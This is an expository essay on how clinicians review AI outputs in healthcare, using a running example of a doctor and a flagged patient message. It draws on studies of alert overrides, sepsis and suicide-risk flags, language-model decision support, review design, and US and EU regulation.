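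Ruth told Dr Lund about her brother's death without being asked. To use that information, he has to remember it when the flag appears and see that it matters. The doctors in the recorded visits had an easier task in some ways, because they had just heard the patient speak, could ask more questions, and had no risk score to influence them. In the 2013 study, they still left about four in ten of the known circumstances out of their plans. Dr Lund may be more likely to remember because he has known Ruth for a long time, but none of these studies tested that.

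A flag can also lead a clinician to learn context she didn't have. One HealthPartners case manager told Yarborough and colleagues that she had not always asked people directly about suicidal thoughts, partly because she worried about making them uncomfortable. She had to ask the people on the model's list. Most didn't mind, and their answers sometimes surprised her.

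## Records and trials of systems in use

Clinics' software logs what clinicians do with each alert, so clinics can study human review without hidden recorders. Prescribing software also prompts clinicians to give a reason when they disagree with it.

### Reasons for overriding drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software checks it against the patient's recorded allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and warns the doctor of any conflict. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, often after choosing a reason from a list. If Dr Lund prescribes sertraline while citalopram is still on Ruth's medication list, the software may warn him that she would be taking two drugs of the same class. He overrides the alert because he is stopping the citalopram. His reason is context because the software had no record that he was stopping it.

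Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 drug alerts at a large American health center. Clinicians overrode 53% of them. The researchers checked the charts for 600 of the overrides and judged 53% of those appropriate.

In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018) found that clinicians treating hospital patients overrode 73% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of all overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert.

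| What the alert was about | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| A cheaper or preferred drug | 82.5% |
| The patient's age | 26.4% |
| The patient's kidney function | 2.2% |

Clinicians did best where the software was likely to lack a relevant fact. A recorded allergy may be decades old, and the patient may have taken the drug safely since. Two similar drugs may be on a list only because a doctor is replacing one with the other. A kidney alert, by contrast, uses a blood test and a dose that are both in the record. Clinicians who overrode it were mostly disagreeing about facts the software had, and the reviewers judged that they were nearly always wrong.

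This comparison favors context over re-checking, but it is an imperfect test. The reviewers used different criteria for each type of alert, and because they worked from charts, they could have missed a good reason that nobody wrote down. Many duplicate-drug alerts are also badly designed. If the software linked the new prescription to the order stopping the old one, Dr Lund would not need to explain.

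The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are less informative. *Characteristics and Consequences of Drug Allergy Alert Overrides in a Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Hsieh, Kuperman and colleagues, 2004) found that doctors at an academic hospital overrode about 80% of allergy alerts. About a third of their reasons were that the patient did not have the allergy or tolerated the drug, and another tenth were that the patient was already taking it. Those are facts about the patient, though the software may already have had some of them. A little over half of the reasons amounted to "aware, will monitor", which does not explain why the drug was safe for that patient.

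A hospital also cannot assume that the reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are accurate. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by primary care providers who overrode them especially often. They judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of those, the provider had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the charts showed that this happened in only 43. In 78 of the 496 cases, the provider stated that the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but the researchers found no evidence of it.

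Some of those 78 providers may have known something missing from the chart, such as a prescription from another clinic. Others may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest, and reviewers can't distinguish the two groups from the charts alone.

### Sepsis alerts that clinicians confirm or dismiss

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) to warn of sepsis. When it raises an alert, a clinician evaluates the patient and records whether she agrees with the alert.

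*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers two years of the sepsis warning system's use at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated, or about 34% of all alerts. The system had flagged 82% of the 9,805 patients whom the researchers later identified as having sepsis.

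The same group compared outcomes for 6,877 patients with sepsis in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022). The system had flagged all of these patients before anyone gave them antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a risk of dying in the hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients, after adjustment for how ill they were. In the companion study, patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly also got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner.

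These results don't show that confirming an alert saves lives. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert and order antibiotics within minutes, but she would have ordered them even without it. Patients whose sepsis is hard to recognize more often end up in the other group, and they may do worse for reasons the adjustment can't capture.

The comparison is even less informative about the value of review, because every patient in it had sepsis, so any clinician who dismissed an alert was wrong. It leaves out clinicians who correctly dismissed an alert, perhaps because they knew that the patient's abnormal blood test was normal for her. To measure what review adds, researchers would have to count both the needless treatment that dismissals prevented and the necessary treatment they delayed.

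### Veterans flagged for suicide risk

In some programs, the clinician's main task is to act on an algorithm's flag rather than decide whether it is right. REACH VET, which the US Veterans Health Administration introduced in 2017, searches patients' records for 61 risk factors and identifies the 0.1% of veterans at highest estimated risk of suicide. The provider who last treated each veteran then contacts them. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* (Lauderdale, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an evaluation that compared veterans before and after the program began. Suicide attempts and mental health admissions fell, and veterans kept more outpatient appointments and completed more safety plans, which set out what a person will do in a crisis. Deaths by suicide did not change, though there may have been too few for the evaluation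 to detect a difference.

Unlike the program, the provider may remember the veteran and can ask him what has happened recently. Asking could matter a good deal, since Lauderdale and colleagues report that the program can take up to two weeks to identify someone at risk. The score might not yet reflect a bereavement from last week, even if somebody had recorded it. Critics also point out that the program's risk factors mainly predict suicide among white men, so a provider may have more to correct when the patient is a woman or belongs to a minority.

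The improvement in attempts and admissions came from the whole package of a list, a phone call and whatever care followed. It could have occurred whether providers used everything they knew about each veteran or read the same script to all of them. To distinguish these possibilities, the evaluation would need data on which veterans the providers thought the score was wrong about, and what happened to those veterans afterward.

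### Messages that may signal a crisis

Services that screen patients' messages differ in who receives the flags. At Cerebral, the flags go to crisis specialists who have never met the patient. Swaminathan and colleagues reported that a specialist typically saw a flagged message within about ten minutes, compared with nine hours before the system existed, but they did not report whether fewer patients came to harm.

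Talkspace, another American company that provides therapy online, sends the alert to the patient's own therapist. If Ruth used Talkspace, her alert would go to someone who had read her jokes before. The company's software has analyzed patients' messages since 2019 and had flagged 32,000 people by late 2023. In Fierce Healthcare's *AI in action*, Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, says a therapist always has to look at an alert "to understand the context in which the alert is coming".

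Cohen gives a good reason for choosing that reviewer, but no figures on how therapists use what they know. The company reports that 83% of its providers find the feature useful, but that doesn't show how many flags they reject or whether they are right to reject them. The share of flags that were false is also unclear. Fierce Healthcare puts it at 17% because the algorithm's accuracy was nearly 83%, but accuracy normally also counts the messages that the software correctly left alone, so the share could be much higher or lower.

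NeuroFlow, whose app invites patients to keep a journal, studied 425 people whose entries its software had flagged for suicidal thoughts. About 19% had not completed the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire that includes a question about such thoughts. Nearly half of the others had completed it without reporting any. The company concluded that clinicians might not have identified 58% of the 425 without the software.

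However, all 425 were in the study because the software had flagged them, and it searched for words and phrases from a list. When a patient denied suicidal thoughts, the questionnaire may have missed them or the software may have flagged a figure of speech. Clinicians read the flagged entries, partly to improve the software. Their judgments would help to show which explanation was more common, especially if they had also spoken to the patients.

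A company could measure the value of knowing a patient by sending the same flags and charts to her therapist and to a crisis specialist who doesn't know her, then comparing their performance.

### A language model that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, a language model reviews the clinician's work while she is still with the patient. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. As an officer fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends what she has typed to GPT-4o whenever she moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis. The tool then shows a green check mark if there is no concern, a yellow bell that she may open, or a red pop-up that she has to acknowledge. She can always leave her decision unchanged.

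Two studies have tested this tool in the same network, but on different visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe its introduction to half of Penda's officers between January and April 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a randomized trial that started four days after the first study ended. They tested AI Consult 2.0 and call the earlier study's tool "almost identical".

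| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Efforts to make officers use the tool | Coaching, rankings and praise | None added |
| Diagnosis | 16% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Treatment | 13% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high |
| How patients did with the tool | 3.8% not feeling better | 2.2% had a treatment failure |
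| How patients did without it | 4.3% not feeling better | 2.0% had a treatment failure |

The trial counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. Neither difference was statistically significant. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a benefit of five per 1,000.

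Some officers in the comparison group had probably also used the tool before, because half of Penda's officers had just spent up to 11 weeks with AI Consult and the trial then drew new random groups. During those weeks, the share of their visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some errors without its help. If they kept those habits in the comparison group, the tool would look less useful than it was.

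The reported improvements in diagnosis and treatment are based on ratings by doctors who read the notes but hadn't met the patients. In the 2025 study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyze, 108 physicians rated 5,666 visits. AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. A fuller note can also reflect better care. For instance, the tool raises a red alert if vital signs are missing, and an officer who then takes the patient's temperature learns something new. Raters who see only the note can't always tell whether the care itself improved.

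Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed a study at two Nigerian clinics so that the physician judging care plans could notice mistakes that didn't show in the notes. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and judged the plans without knowing which were written with the model's help.

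Fourteen days of follow-up can also miss a benefit to a patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Kenyan clinician, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a sign of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. If she had sent him home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

### What officers did with red alerts

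The trial's expert panel, six Kenyan family physicians, found few good reasons for officers to disagree with AI Consult, although officers should often have them because they know things about their patients that they haven't typed. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in only 284 cases.

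Officers rejected the advice in 232 decisions, so in at least 484 of the 716 decisions the panel considered unjustified, the officer had followed the advice at least in part. Presumably the panel mainly objected to officers who followed only part of a good recommendation. If it approved of all 195 decisions in which officers followed the advice fully, it approved of at most 89 of the other 805, or 11%. That is a much lower share than for overrides of drug alerts, about half or more of which reviewers considered appropriate.

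But the trial recorded what the officers did, not why they did it. More than 40% of the visits in the 2025 study were paid for in cash. An officer who left out a recommended test may have known that the patient couldn't afford it or had refused it, or she may have been in a hurry. Unless she wrote down the reason, the panel could not have known it. The panel's verdict is strong evidence that officers often failed to act on good advice, but weaker evidence about how often they had information the model lacked.

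Penda's managers had the same difficulty during the 2025 study. They tracked how often a visit ended with an alert still red. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among officers who could see the alerts than among those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that an officer might not have seen the alert, might not have read it, or might have decided not to follow it. Penda then coached its officers and showed each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues', and the rate fell substantially.

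A ranking like this counts a well-founded disagreement as a failure. An officer who knows why the alert is wrong can accept a worse score, follow advice that doesn't suit her patient, or type the missing fact into the notes. If she adds the fact, the model runs again when she leaves the notes field, and the red alert may disappear. But the alert may also disappear because she changed the prescription, and the rate of alerts left red counts both as successes. Penda would have to compare successive versions of the record to distinguish the two cases.

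### Why accepted outputs are so hard to interpret

Logs record which button a clinician pressed, but seldom why. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert may have noticed that the software used an old blood test, may know that the patient has just run up the stairs, or may just want to close the window. Only the second reason is clearly context. Having clinicians pick a reason from a list helps if the list separates such cases and they choose honestly, but the drug alerts show that we can't assume either.

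Records are worse for accepted outputs, because software seldom requires clinicians to give a reason for agreeing. In the Oregon clinics described earlier, clinicians left most of the risk ratings unchanged. Some will have thought about the patient's family, housing and state of mind before deciding that the rating was about right, while others may have clicked through the list, but the record is the same in both cases.

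A clinician can also agree with the software because of something it doesn't know. Suppose Dr Lund would normally dismiss the flag on Ruth's message as one of her jokes, but accepts it because her brother has just died. The log would show that he agreed with the software, so counting only overrides would miss what his knowledge of Ruth contributed.

The time a clinician spends on a draft gives a little evidence of whether they reviewed it. A clinician who accepts a long draft two seconds after opening it can't have read it. But a three-minute gap might mean careful reading or a conversation with a colleague, and two seconds is long enough for Dr Lund to recall a relevant fact, such as a funeral.

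### Two reviews of the research

Research on these systems has the same gaps as the logs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Researchers reported some benefit in 121 of them, such as better accuracy, faster work or greater acceptance by users. Relatively few studies measured the effects on patients. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four defined success by patient outcomes in real care.

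Most of the 140 studies concerned diagnosis, usually from images. Of those, 67 compared clinicians working with and without AI, but only 36 of the 67 also reported how the AI performed alone. Strong and colleagues' total of 121 favorable studies is therefore mostly evidence about what AI adds to clinicians, and does not establish what clinicians add to AI.

The literature review also shows that researchers rarely study human review itself. In the 57 studies that measured clinicians' trust in AI, researchers asked clinicians about it in 41 and observed behavior such as overrides in 17. Only six measured whether that trust was appropriate, for example by checking whether clinicians relied on the AI when it was right. In another six of the 140 studies, researchers proposed ways to hold people accountable, such as recording when and how AI had influenced a decision. Strong and colleagues warn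 that clinicians who sign off AI drafts may slip into "passive checking", and that researchers often leave out the work of verifying drafts when they calculate the time saved.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a smaller review, of 12 studies, on what happens after hospitals start using a system. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians in developing and testing the software, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing it afterward. This doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, because 12 studies are few and a hospital may have an arrangement that a research paper doesn't mention. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58% of American hospitals did some monitoring after introducing AI in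 2024, though most of those did not check continuously for declining performance.

Monitoring a system is also a different task from reviewing its outputs. A hospital may require a clinician to read every alert but have nobody collect what the clinicians find. If ten nurses separately dismiss the same false alarm because their patients were brushing their teeth, each has used context correctly, but other nurses will keep getting the alarm unless somebody puts the dismissals together.

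## Designing review so that it collects context

A review screen with only buttons to accept or reject an output does not record what the clinician knew. Hospitals can change this by giving the reviewer a different job. The jobs below differ mainly in what happens to a fact like the death of Ruth's brother.

| The reviewer's job | What becomes of a fact the model lacks |
|---|---|
| Approve or reject a finished output | It affects the decision if she thinks of it, but the reason goes unrecorded |
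| Judge the case first, then see the output | It goes into her first answer, mixed with her opinion |
| State what the model did not know | She enters it and the system updates its output |
| Answer the model's questions | She enters it if the model asks |
| Review only some cases | It helps only if the system sends her that patient's case |

### Approving a finished output

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of review on g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. Actors played the patients in 60 scripted cases. While g-AMIE took each patient's history, a second program checked its replies and rewrote any that contained a diagnosis or advice. g-AMIE then wrote a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. Later, a primary care doctor read the note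 and message alongside the transcript, edited them, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

The doctors sent the message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. Other physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing, and judged that the edits had improved them in four cases and made them worse in 13. The doctors consistently corrected statements that g-AMIE had fabricated, and many of their other edits only shortened its long notes. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the doctors and the raters may have had different purposes, since some doctors edited for billing or later care. That could explain some of the 13 cases, but the edits still improved the diagnoses in only four of 60.

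Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but they still found the work demanding.

The actors' scripts contained facts that g-AMIE never asked about, but the doctors could not question the patients from the review screen, and they complained about this in interviews. They could only re-check the note against the transcript or hand the case on.

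In a newer trial from Lahore, Qazi and colleagues added warnings to the outputs. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a colored light. The light reflected the average of three language models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry, the researchers planned to show red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between.

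Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the first Lahore trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so warnings might recover about half of such a loss, although the two trials used different models and physicians. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own errors, because models can share the same weaknesses.

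A colored light takes almost no time to read, but it can only direct the reviewer to errors that the rating models can detect. Suppose software drafts a cheerful reply to Ruth, and three models rate it. None of them has information about her brother, so all three might give the reply high confidence, and a green light might appear beside the draft that Dr Lund most needs to stop. Such warnings improve re-checking, but they could discourage a clinician from adding context.

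### Judging the case first

A doctor who answers before seeing the model's answer can't simply adopt it. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a colleague. One group read the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them.

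In both groups, the model could also produce a table of the possible diagnoses, showing whether the physician, the model or both had suggested each one, with the evidence for and against it. The physician could then discuss the case with the model.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references only | 75% | not reported |
| Model first | 85% | 631 seconds |
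| Physician first | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Model alone | 87% | not applicable |

The paper's abstract gives the model's score as 90%, which seems to be the median rather than the average. Neither group of physicians did better than the model alone, and the three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance. However, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Answering first also took about a minute longer, or a minute and a half excluding six participants who did not follow the instructions.

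The model's advice was mostly good, which may explain why these results seem to favor showing its output first. A physician who scores 75% will usually gain by deferring to a model that scores 87%. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians defer more when they see a language model's explanation before forming their own view. Answering first should protect them when the model is wrong, but there was no sign of this in the heart-sound experiment.

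A clinician who judges a case before seeing the model's answer preserves her own view, including anything she knows that the model doesn't. But the model can then copy her. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. When physicians answered first, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of cases, even though the model was instructed to disregard their answers. When the model went first, the figure was 3%. That is surprisingly low, since those physicians could read the model's list before writing their own, so the contrast may exaggerate the copying. If the model does copy, its agreement is no evidence that the physician is right.

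A designer could avoid this by giving the model the clinician's facts but not the clinician's conclusions. The model's input would include the death of Ruth's brother last week, but not Dr Lund's opinion that she is joking. The model would then have the context, and its assessment could still differ from Dr Lund's.

Physicians could use the discussion after the synthesis to add missing context, but the trial could not show whether they would, because every case was written. One physician used it to point out that a temperature of 99.6°F was not a fever, and the model accepted the correction. This was re-checking, because the temperature was already in the case. Of the 43 physicians who answered first, 14 never wrote anything beyond what the procedure required. An optional box for context would probably stay empty at least as often in a busy clinic.

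### Asking for the missing fact

A system can prompt reviewers to estimate how much its forecast should change because of information it lacked, rather than to make their own forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* calls this estimate a private information adjustment, and proves that it leads to more accurate predictions than the person's own forecast if people are somewhat inconsistent.

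The earlier example, in which the outcome is X + U + noise, shows why. The algorithm uses only X, while the clinician knows both X and U. Suppose her slips in weighing X have a variance of 1, and her slips in weighing U have a variance of 0.33, the same as U itself. If she gives a full forecast, the algorithm can subtract X from it, but that leaves U plus both kinds of slip. If she gives only an adjustment for U, it doesn't include her slips in weighing X. With the best simple weighting, her forecast lowers the algorithm's squared error from 1.33 to 1.27, and her adjustment lowers it to 1.17. Knowing U exactly would lower it to 1.00.

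The advantage disappears for someone who is perfectly consistent, and shrinks for someone who is erratic about the facts that only she knows. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. Clinicians could still double count. For example, Dr Lund might enter the full effect of Ruth's bereavement as his adjustment, although the score already includes part of it.

Asking him for the fact alone avoids this, but then the system has to determine how much it matters. A statistical model can't do that until it has records from many patients that note a recent death and what happened later. A language model can use the fact immediately, as Penda's does when an officer adds to her notes, but it may draw the wrong conclusion, as GPT-4 did when it raised false alarms about patients who had never attempted suicide. A clinic would need to test such updates before relying on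 them.

Another possibility is for the clinician to make the first estimate and the software to adjust it. UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a planned trial in which about 100 clinicians will read eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the probability of five diagnoses. In some cases, the software will use the AI's result to update the clinician's estimate instead of showing a separate probability. Half of the AI results will be deliberately misleading. The update multiplies the clinician's odds, which is correct only if the AI's evidence doesn't overlap with what the clinician used. It suits an AI that reads a scan the clinician hasn't seen. If the AI has read the same history as the clinician, the software will count that evidence twice.

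All of these methods rely on the clinician to notice what is missing. A model could instead list its inputs and prompt the clinician for anything missing. Whether language models will do so is disputed. Lange, an expert quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), says that a thoughtful clinician facing an unfamiliar case would ask for more information, but that the model would instead give a recommendation with the same confidence score as for a textbook case.

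g-AMIE did ask, because its designers had required it to. It first took a general history, then drew up possible diagnoses and put questions that would help to distinguish between them. Finally it read a summary back to the patient and invited corrections. It covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, compared with 40% to 52% for two groups of clinicians who worked under the same restrictions. The clinicians had no training in this unusual task, and Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good doctor would not ask about everything on such a list. Still, a model with the right instructions can collect a good deal of context directly from a patient, and that takes up the patient's time rather than the doctor's.

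A question that has to go to the clinician should be narrow, because redundant questions made some of Cohen and colleagues' notes worse. If the software already has the prescription, it shouldn't ask Dr Lund to type it in.

### Sending only some cases to a person

A hospital can save the most time by having clinicians review fewer cases, but it then has to decide which ones.

One method is to look for disagreement between readers. In research on eye disease, two specialists often read each photograph of the retina, and an arbiter settles any disagreement. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* replaced one of the specialists with an AI, which greatly reduced human reading and kept accuracy comparable in some of the settings tested. The method finds photographs that are hard to read, but it can't identify a patient whose history changes what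 a clear photograph means, because neither reader has the history.

A system can also pass questions it can't answer to people. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India. If the bot can't answer a worker's question, nurse-midwives vote on an answer. The bot can use that answer for later questions, so nobody has to supply the same knowledge twice. But this works only if the bot detects that it can't answer, and software that misreads Ruth's message may not detect its error.

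Mo, a chatbot offered by the telehealth company Alan, is at the other extreme. A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, can edit replies or take over the conversation, and reviews the whole transcript at the end. The number of doctors available therefore limits how many patients Mo can serve.

To collect context, reviewers should be given the cases where clinicians are likely to know more than the model, and the model's confidence can't identify those cases. The radiologists' results favored leaving many X-rays to the AI, but that policy sorted patients by the AI's prediction. A better starting point is Alur and colleagues' method of finding patients whom experts can tell apart but the algorithm can't. A clinic could also use simple signs that the input is out of date. For example, it could send Dr Lund every flagged message from a patient whose prescription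 had changed since the software last read her record, or who had phoned the clinic that week.

### A form for Ruth's message

Suppose Dr Lund's clinic replaces its accept and reject buttons with a short form. The software fills in what it can, and he completes the rest.

| Field | Entry for Ruth |
|---|---|
| What the software used | Only the text of this message (filled in automatically) |
| Recent events the record may not show | Her brother died last week |
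| Medication started, stopped or changed | Citalopram stopped and sertraline started four days ago (filled in automatically, confirmed by Dr Lund) |
| What the patient meant | Can't tell. She has joked like this for ten years, but her brother was alive then |
| How you know | Ten years as her doctor. Have not spoken to her today |
| Next step | Ring her this afternoon |

The form has no field for a probability, so Dr Lund has no estimate to multiply by six. The clinic could instead adopt a rule that somebody speaks to the patient the same day if there has been a recent loss or a new drug and the clinician can't tell what she meant. The entries also go into the record, so a colleague on duty that evening will know about the brother.

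One field on the form would record the basis for the reviewer's correction: the wording alone, knowledge of the patient, or a conversation with her today. The clinic could then separate corrections of the software's reading from corrections that add information the software didn't have. After a few hundred forms, it would know how common each kind was and could check both against what happened to the patients.

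The most likely failure is that clinicians will rush through the form. Many will leave "recent events" blank, which could mean that nothing has happened, that the clinician doesn't know, or that she skipped the question to save time. Software that treats all three as "no recent events" would be wrong about some of the patients who most need attention. Separate options for "I asked and there was nothing" and "I don't know" would help, but only if clinicians chose between them honestly, and the reasons doctors gave for overriding drug alerts suggest that some won't.

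The field for what the patient meant could do more harm than the others. If Dr Lund were in a hurry, he might choose "joke" and close the flag. Because he has known Ruth for ten years, anyone who read the form later would be less inclined to question his decision, even if it was a bad one. The clinic could guard against this by not letting clinicians close a flag based on their knowledge of a patient's humor when the form also shows a recent loss, though this would sometimes lead to an unnecessary phone call.

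The form could also work as intended without helping patients. When clinicians in Chicago saw patients' circumstances on the screen, they adapted slightly more plans, but the patients did no better. And if only flagged messages brought up the form, Dr Lund would not see it when a bereaved patient sent a harmless-looking request for a repeat prescription. If the form took 30 seconds and the clinic received 200 messages a day, using it for every message would take 100 minutes a day, compared with five minutes for ten flagged messages.

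Some patients will object as well. Ruth mentioned the death to explain why she had to move an appointment, and may not want it stored in a suicide-risk system. The field should hold only facts relevant to the decision, and she should be able to see and correct the entry.

### What the rules expect of a reviewer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies much medical AI as high-risk and requires human oversight of it (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025, *Balancing Innovation and Control*). Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

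These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need outside safety certification, including many medical devices. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage.

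The oversight described in Article 14 is mostly re-checking. A reviewer who had never met the patient could notice a malfunction, resist automation bias and interpret the output. The article also lets reviewers disregard an output, which Dr Lund may do because of something he knows about the patient. But it doesn't require them to know or find out anything about the patient beyond what the system received. The Act separately requires hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which a stranger to the patient could also have.

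Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives clinicians recommendations is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains how developers can meet these conditions. A clinician who reviews the basis of a recommendation is re-checking it. The guidance comes closer to collecting context where it recommends that developers show clinicians relevant unknowns, such as missing input data, because a clinician who sees a gap may be able to fill it. But software can report a missing value only if it has a field for it, and a model that reads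 only message text has no field for a death in the family. The conditions apply to the software, so they don't oblige a clinician to look for anything.

A hospital could therefore comply with both sets of rules and have its outputs reviewed by someone who contributes no context at all.

### What mock jurors rewarded

Clinicians also think about what might happen in court. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2026) asked 282 people to judge an invented case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and has a brain scan. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Staff then give the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous during a brain bleed, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

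Among participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (75%) decided that he had failed in his duty of care. Among the others, who read that he had interpreted the scan before seeing the result and again afterward, 74 of 140 (53%) decided the same.

The second radiologist was no more accurate than the first. He missed the bleed twice, the second time with a correct AI warning in front of him, and the patient suffered the same injury. The jurors were more lenient with him because he had read the scan before seeing the warning as well as after. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the researchers' suggestion that reading the scan twice may look like deliberate professional judgment, and reading it once like passive deference to the machine. The explanation about deference fits this case badly,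 because neither radiologist deferred to the AI. Perhaps the jurors thought that a doctor who had formed his own view was more entitled to disagree with the AI.

This rewards radiologists for forming an opinion before looking at the output and keeping proof of it. That could be worthwhile if it also reduced errors. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone. Reading first is supposed to prevent this, but it takes longer, and the experiments on answering first show that its effect on accuracy is uncertain. A radiologist under pressure could also record a hasty first reading just to have one on file.

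Agreeing with an alarm is safer still, at least for the clinician, because a radiologist who had accepted this AI's warning would not have been in court. According to a news report by AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. If it would not, a legally cautious radiologist would accept every alarm and document an independent view before accepting an all-clear.

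The jurors did not hear about any fact that the AI lacked, so the study doesn't show how they would treat a decision based on context. If Dr Lund dismissed the flag and Ruth then came to harm, his note about ten years of jokes might show that he had thought about her carefully. But a lawyer could also use the form to prove that he knew about her brother and did nothing. Clinicians who fear this may leave the field blank. A clinic that wants honest entries should probably ask its lawyers about this risk before introducing the form.

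### The case for less review

Review delays care, takes clinicians' time away from patients even when the draft is correct, and sometimes makes a good output worse. In Vedadi and colleagues' study, doctors' edits harmed the diagnosis about three times as often as they improved it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who worked with the model did no better than the model alone, and some changed their decisions for the worse after consulting it. Bignami and colleagues support human oversight but accept that it is not always practical or necessary for every output. They propose matching the level of oversight to the harm an error could do.

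Delay matters most when the risk is highest. If Cerebral sent its flags to each patient's own clinician instead of its crisis specialists, the reviewer would know more about the patient, but some patients would wait until the clinician's next working day.

Supporters of review can reply that these studies mostly tested re-checking. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's notes had only the transcript, and the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study had the same written case as the model. Poor results under those conditions are a reason to stop asking clinicians to redo every diagnosis from the same information, but they don't show what would happen if clinicians were asked for missing facts. Such facts may also matter in too few cases to affect an average score, and a policy based on average scores would then remove review for the patients who need it.

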